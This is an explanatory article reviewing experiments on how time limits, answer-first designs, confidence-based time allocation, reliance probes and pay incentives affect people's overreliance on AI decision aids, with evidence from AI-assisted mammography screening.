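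Showing advice only on request takes little extra time, but a deadline may defeat its purpose. Some hurried users will request it as soon as the case opens, and others will forget that it is available, as several participants in the strike-planning experiment did.

Having people answer before they see the advice has the best evidence under time pressure. In the luggage experiments by Rieger and Manzey, a shorter time limit did little harm to the performance of people who inspected the bag before seeing the advice. In the second alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, hurried people accepted fewer flawed recommendations when they answered first, but they took longer. An employer with a fixed quota might not allow them the extra time.

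An initial answer also has to be good enough to be useful. Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and a person switches to its answer in half of the cases where they disagree.

| First answers right | Aid's mistakes caught | Right advice rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 10% | 85% |
| 60% | 30% | 20% | 75% |

The person with poorer first answers catches fewer of the aid's mistakes and rejects twice as much of its correct advice. If haste made those answers poorer, making people answer first will do more harm as deadlines shorten, unless they realise their first answers are poor and become more willing to change them. They may not, since participants in the study by Cao and colleagues tended to stick to their first answers.

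### Rejecting right advice

People may also hold on to a first answer when they have no deadline. In an experiment reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, then saw a computer program's prediction. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases. The paper suggests that seeing the advice second may have been an important reason. But participants knew that the program was right only 68 per cent of the time, so ignoring it may have been reasonable.

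Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. Advice can correct a mistake only when it differs from what the person already thinks, so people who discount advice they disagree with lose much of its value.

### Clicking through

Users can also learn to satisfy a forcing function without thinking. A reviewer who has to enter an answer before seeing the advice can enter "deny" every time, look at the recommendation and then correct the answer if necessary. In the picture experiment by Holstein and colleagues, many participants clicked to solve a picture themselves and then entered the AI's answer. The meal experiment gives little idea of how common this would become at work, because participants used each design for only 13 questions.

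If people have to answer first, an organisation can at least check its records for this behaviour. Suppose half of all claims should be denied. If a reviewer always enters "deny", about half of those first answers will be right, and many will probably arrive within a second or two. Managers could compare the accuracy of the first answers with the reviewer's accuracy on a sample of cases judged without the aid. A forced wait leaves no comparable record, because the computer logs the same delay whether the reviewer studied the file or ignored it.

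## Who should get more time, and on which cases?

Making people answer before they see the advice takes extra seconds on every case, even when the aid is almost certainly right. If the total time is fixed, an organisation could use those seconds on the cases that need them most. Researchers have tried setting longer time limits when the aid is unsure, changing what people see if they rely on the aid too much, and paying people to solve certain cases themselves. An employer can also cut the caseload or leave the easy cases to the software.

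### From 10 to 25 seconds per case

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat overreliance as anchoring, in which people start from the aid's answer and adjust too little. They model a choice between two answers as

odds = (evidence)^α × (advice)^β × (prior)^γ.

Each bracketed term is a ratio showing how strongly that source favours one answer over the other. All three exponents are 1 for someone who weighs everything correctly, and anchoring raises β above 1.

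Suppose a student's record favours a fail by 3 to 1, but an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time predicts a pass. With no prior leaning, the odds of a fail are 3 × 3/7, or about 1.3, so a person who gives the advice the correct weight predicts a fail. If β is 2, the odds drop to 3 × (3/7)², or about 0.55, and the person follows the AI.

Rastogi and colleagues expected people to anchor less on an AI's prediction if they had more time. They asked 47 people online to predict whether 36 students would pass a course, using the AI's prediction and facts such as absences and hours of study. Each person had 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student in different blocks, and could not move on early. For eight students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction to create a mistake that participants knew enough to catch. Participants accepted 52 per cent of these wrong predictions when they had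 10 seconds and 33 per cent when they had 25. This overreliance fell by about one percentage point per extra second (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8).

More time may help people less in catching an aid's ordinary mistakes. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI also made seven mistakes of its own on the other 28 students. Participants rejected about 10 per cent of its predictions for those students, regardless of how much time they had.

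Anchoring may not explain the high agreement, either. The researchers told participants that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, although it was right about only 58 per cent of these students. Participants who believed the higher figure had good reason to agree with the AI.

### Dividing ten minutes among twenty cases

Rastogi and colleagues propose giving the minimum time to each case where the aid is confident and dividing the rest among the others. They prove that this does at least as well as dividing time equally or randomly if extra time never lowers accuracy on the low-confidence cases and never raises it on the high-confidence ones. The second condition is plausible if the aid is more accurate than people on those cases, because people with more time may overrule more of its right answers.

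In an invented example, a reviewer has ten minutes to check an aid's advice on 20 cases. The aid is unsure about eight cases and confident about 12, and it is wrong on five of the 20. The reviewer catches 10 per cent of mistakes with 10 seconds per case, 40 per cent with 30 seconds and 60 per cent with 60 seconds, and never overrules correct advice. The reviewer could use the ten minutes to spend 30 seconds on every case, or to spend 60 seconds on each case where the aid is unsure and 10 seconds on each where it is confident.

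| Where the five mistakes are | Caught with equal time | Caught with more time on unsure cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 unsure, 1 confident | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 unsure, 3 confident | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 unsure, 4 confident | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The unequal division helps only if the aid is more accurate when it is more confident. In the middle row, the aid is wrong on a quarter of the cases in each group, so the reviewer would do better to ignore its confidence. In the bottom row, the aid is confidently wrong, and the reviewer spends eight of the ten minutes on cases that contain only one mistake.

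The two divisions work equally well when three of the five mistakes are among the unsure cases. The aid is then wrong about 38 per cent of the time when unsure and 17 per cent when confident. In this example, a weak link between confidence and accuracy is therefore not enough to justify giving the unsure cases more time, because the reviewer could have caught some mistakes by spending longer on the confident ones. Rastogi and colleagues recommend always leaving some time for the confident cases, because the aid's confidence may be misleading.

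Misplaced confidence also affects how people use the time they have. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people's accuracy improved less with an overconfident AI than with a well-calibrated one. The analysis of one experiment traced the smaller gain to people misusing the overconfident AI's advice.

The same approach can work within a single case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) divides the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects and directs the human reviewer to those where a language model is least certain. For example, the model may be reliable on experimental design but uncertain about whether the evidence supports the claims.

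### Testing the policy

Rastogi and colleagues tested their policy on 479 people with the same kind of task. The AI had seven facts about each student and participants had ten, so participants could sometimes judge better than the AI. The AI was confident about 20 of the 40 students and correct for 60 per cent of students overall.

| Time per student | Accuracy on all students | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
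|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds, no AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| 17.5 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| 10 seconds if the AI was confident, 25 if unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Changing the time limits had no reliable effect unless participants also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Those who saw this were better at catching its low-confidence mistakes (p = 0.003), but they gained less than one extra right answer in 40. Overall, they were not reliably more accurate than the other groups with AI, and people without AI did just as well.

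Seeing the AI's confidence may also explain the result by itself, since no group saw it while having equal time for every student. In a separate experiment, *Are You Really Sure?* found that showing an AI's confidence reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and did not improve performance.

The AI's confidence was not a very good guide to its accuracy. The AI was right on 70 per cent of the students it was confident about, which implies it was right on 50 per cent of the others. Six of its 16 mistakes were therefore in the group that got only 10 seconds. Extra time might not have helped much with those six students, because people without AI were right on them only 30 per cent of the time.

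The shorter limit also did not make people agree with the AI more often. Participants who had 10 seconds for the high-confidence cases agreed with the AI on 84 per cent of them, while those who had 17.5 seconds for every case agreed on 88 per cent. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longer on the AI's weakest predictions gave people a poor impression of it. Staff may likewise treat a time limit as information about the aid, so an employer who varies the limits should explain why.

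### Finding the people who rely too much

Some people need more protection from an aid's mistakes than others. In their follow-up to the alien experiments, Swaroop and colleagues used probe questions to identify people who relied heavily on the aid. These were puzzles on which the system was set up to recommend a wrong medicine. In a first study of 147 people, two easy probes, with advice shown after an initial answer, correctly placed 92 per cent of participants in the more reliant or less reliant half. Adding response times or personality scores did not improve the prediction.

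The 92 per cent is probably optimistic. It comes from one of four groups, which had about 37 people each if they were equal in size. The researchers also measured each person's overreliance during the same ten minutes that the probes appeared.

In the main study, 526 people answered two probes, which took about six minutes on average, and then received one of four kinds of assistance. The version for heavy reliers showed advice first when the AI was certain and no advice when it was uncertain. The version for light reliers showed advice with every puzzle, except that on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, people gave an initial answer before seeing it. The table gives each group's average score minus the AI's.

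| Assistance after the probes | Heavy reliers: score | Heavy reliers: seconds | Light reliers: score | Light reliers: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for their own group | +0.03 | 32.5 | +0.05 | 50.6 |
| Designed for the other group | −0.03 | 37.5 | +0.08 | 39.8 |
| Always advice-first | −0.03 | 31.0 | +0.09 | 43.5 |
| Random mixture | −0.10 | 39.1 | +0.09 | 48.6 |

People who relied heavily on the advice scored 0.06 higher with personalised assistance than when they always saw advice first (p = 0.006), and worked at about the same speed. Those who relied on it lightly gained nothing from their personalised version, and the improvement across all participants was not significant (p = 0.11).

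The gain for heavy reliers depended on perfectly accurate uncertainty labels. The researchers labelled the AI uncertain whenever it recommended a wrong medicine and certain otherwise, so the version for heavy reliers withheld every wrong recommendation and no valid one. A real aid would withhold some good advice and show some bad advice.

The results also support withholding uncertain advice more than they support personalising it. Light reliers scored at least as well with the heavy reliers' version as with their own, and were about 11 seconds faster per puzzle with it. Giving everyone that version would have made the probes unnecessary. *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making*, an earlier workshop paper by Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, also found that adapting the assistance to the question gave good trade-offs between time and accuracy.

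People's early experience with an AI may affect how much they check its advice later. People who relied on the AI only lightly accepted 41 per cent of its wrong medicines when they had their own version of the assistance, but only 18 per cent when they had a random mixture of versions. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the mixture taught people to verify the advice. If so, new staff might benefit from seeing several kinds of assistance before their employer settles on one.

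Probes would be easier to use in some jobs than in others. Airports already use them to keep baggage screeners alert, but a doctor would recognise a fake patient. Each probe also takes time away from real cases.

### Paying people to solve cases themselves

In the picture experiment by Holstein and colleagues, first posted in November 2025, participants chose how to divide five minutes among 30 pictures, and the researchers tried to influence that choice through pay. A targeted bonus applied only to pictures on which the AI's confidence was below 50 per cent. The maximum payout was £1.80 under every pay scheme.

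| Pay for a correct answer | Pictures completed | Accuracy | AI's answer accepted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 25.4 | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 26.9 | 63.2% | 13.0% |
| 3p, plus 6p if solved alone when the AI was unsure | 23.6 | 65.3% | 19.9% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance of the AI's answer, although some participants then entered the same answer themselves. The effects on accuracy were tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly statistically significant, using a method that weighted some participants more than others. In an ordinary comparison of 60 people per group, differences this small could easily arise by chance.

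The targeted bonus seemed to help most on the pictures it was meant for, those that people usually judge better than the AI. Accuracy on these was 57.3 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent under ordinary pay. With the bonus, participants also reported a higher mental workload, which may partly explain why they completed fewer pictures.

If the AI is confidently wrong, however, people earn nothing extra for finding the mistake.

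### Automating the easy cases or cutting the caseload

An organisation can save more time by accepting confident verdicts automatically. In the twenty-case example, the reviewer would spend 60 seconds on each of the eight unsure cases and finish in eight minutes. If four of the five mistakes are among those cases, the reviewer catches 2.4 mistakes on average, almost as many as the 2.5 caught in ten minutes by also glancing at the confident cases. If four of the five are instead among the confident cases, the reviewer catches only 0.6.

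*Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for deciding when it is safe to skip review. The organisation divides three by the highest acceptable error rate and audits that many cases of the same kind. If the limit is 1 per cent, it needs about 300 audits without a mistake. Finding no mistakes in 140 AI-written briefs showed only that the error rate was probably below 2.1 per cent, and that upper bound should be higher because the briefs came from just 20 sets of documents.

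Cutting each reviewer's caseload gives them more time on every case without relying on the aid's confidence. If a second reviewer takes half of the 20 cases, both can spend 60 seconds on each, and together they catch three of the five mistakes, whichever cases those are in. This doubles the staff time, and it helps only if reviewers use the extra seconds to check.

Rastogi, Swaroop, Holstein and their colleagues all tested their methods on people recruited online, not on staff doing their own jobs. Breast screening, where two radiologists often read each mammogram, provides evidence from real work. According to *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index*, interim results from the randomised MASAI trial showed a 20 per cent higher cancer detection rate with one radiologist using AI than with two working without it.

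*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women in Germany and kept both radiologists on each case. With AI support, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed. Neither result shows how dividing a radiologist's time differently would affect reliance on the AI.

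Saving time at one stage can also create work at another. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if the share of women recalled rose from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent, the extra work would take more time than was saved by replacing one of the two readers with AI.

An aid's thresholds may also need to change once it is in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which replacing the second reader with Google's system would cut reading time by 32 per cent. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that its threshold needed recalibrating. An organisation using the old threshold to decide which cases to skip could have skipped the wrong ones.

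Tests can also give reviewers more time than they would have on the job. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants checked lawsuits in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded. They had up to ten minutes per case because they were inexperienced, whereas court staff typically spend about four. If time ran out, the system marked any unfinished legal requirement as satisfied. Under that rule, a shorter limit could let more defective cases through even if reviewers relied on the AI no more than before.
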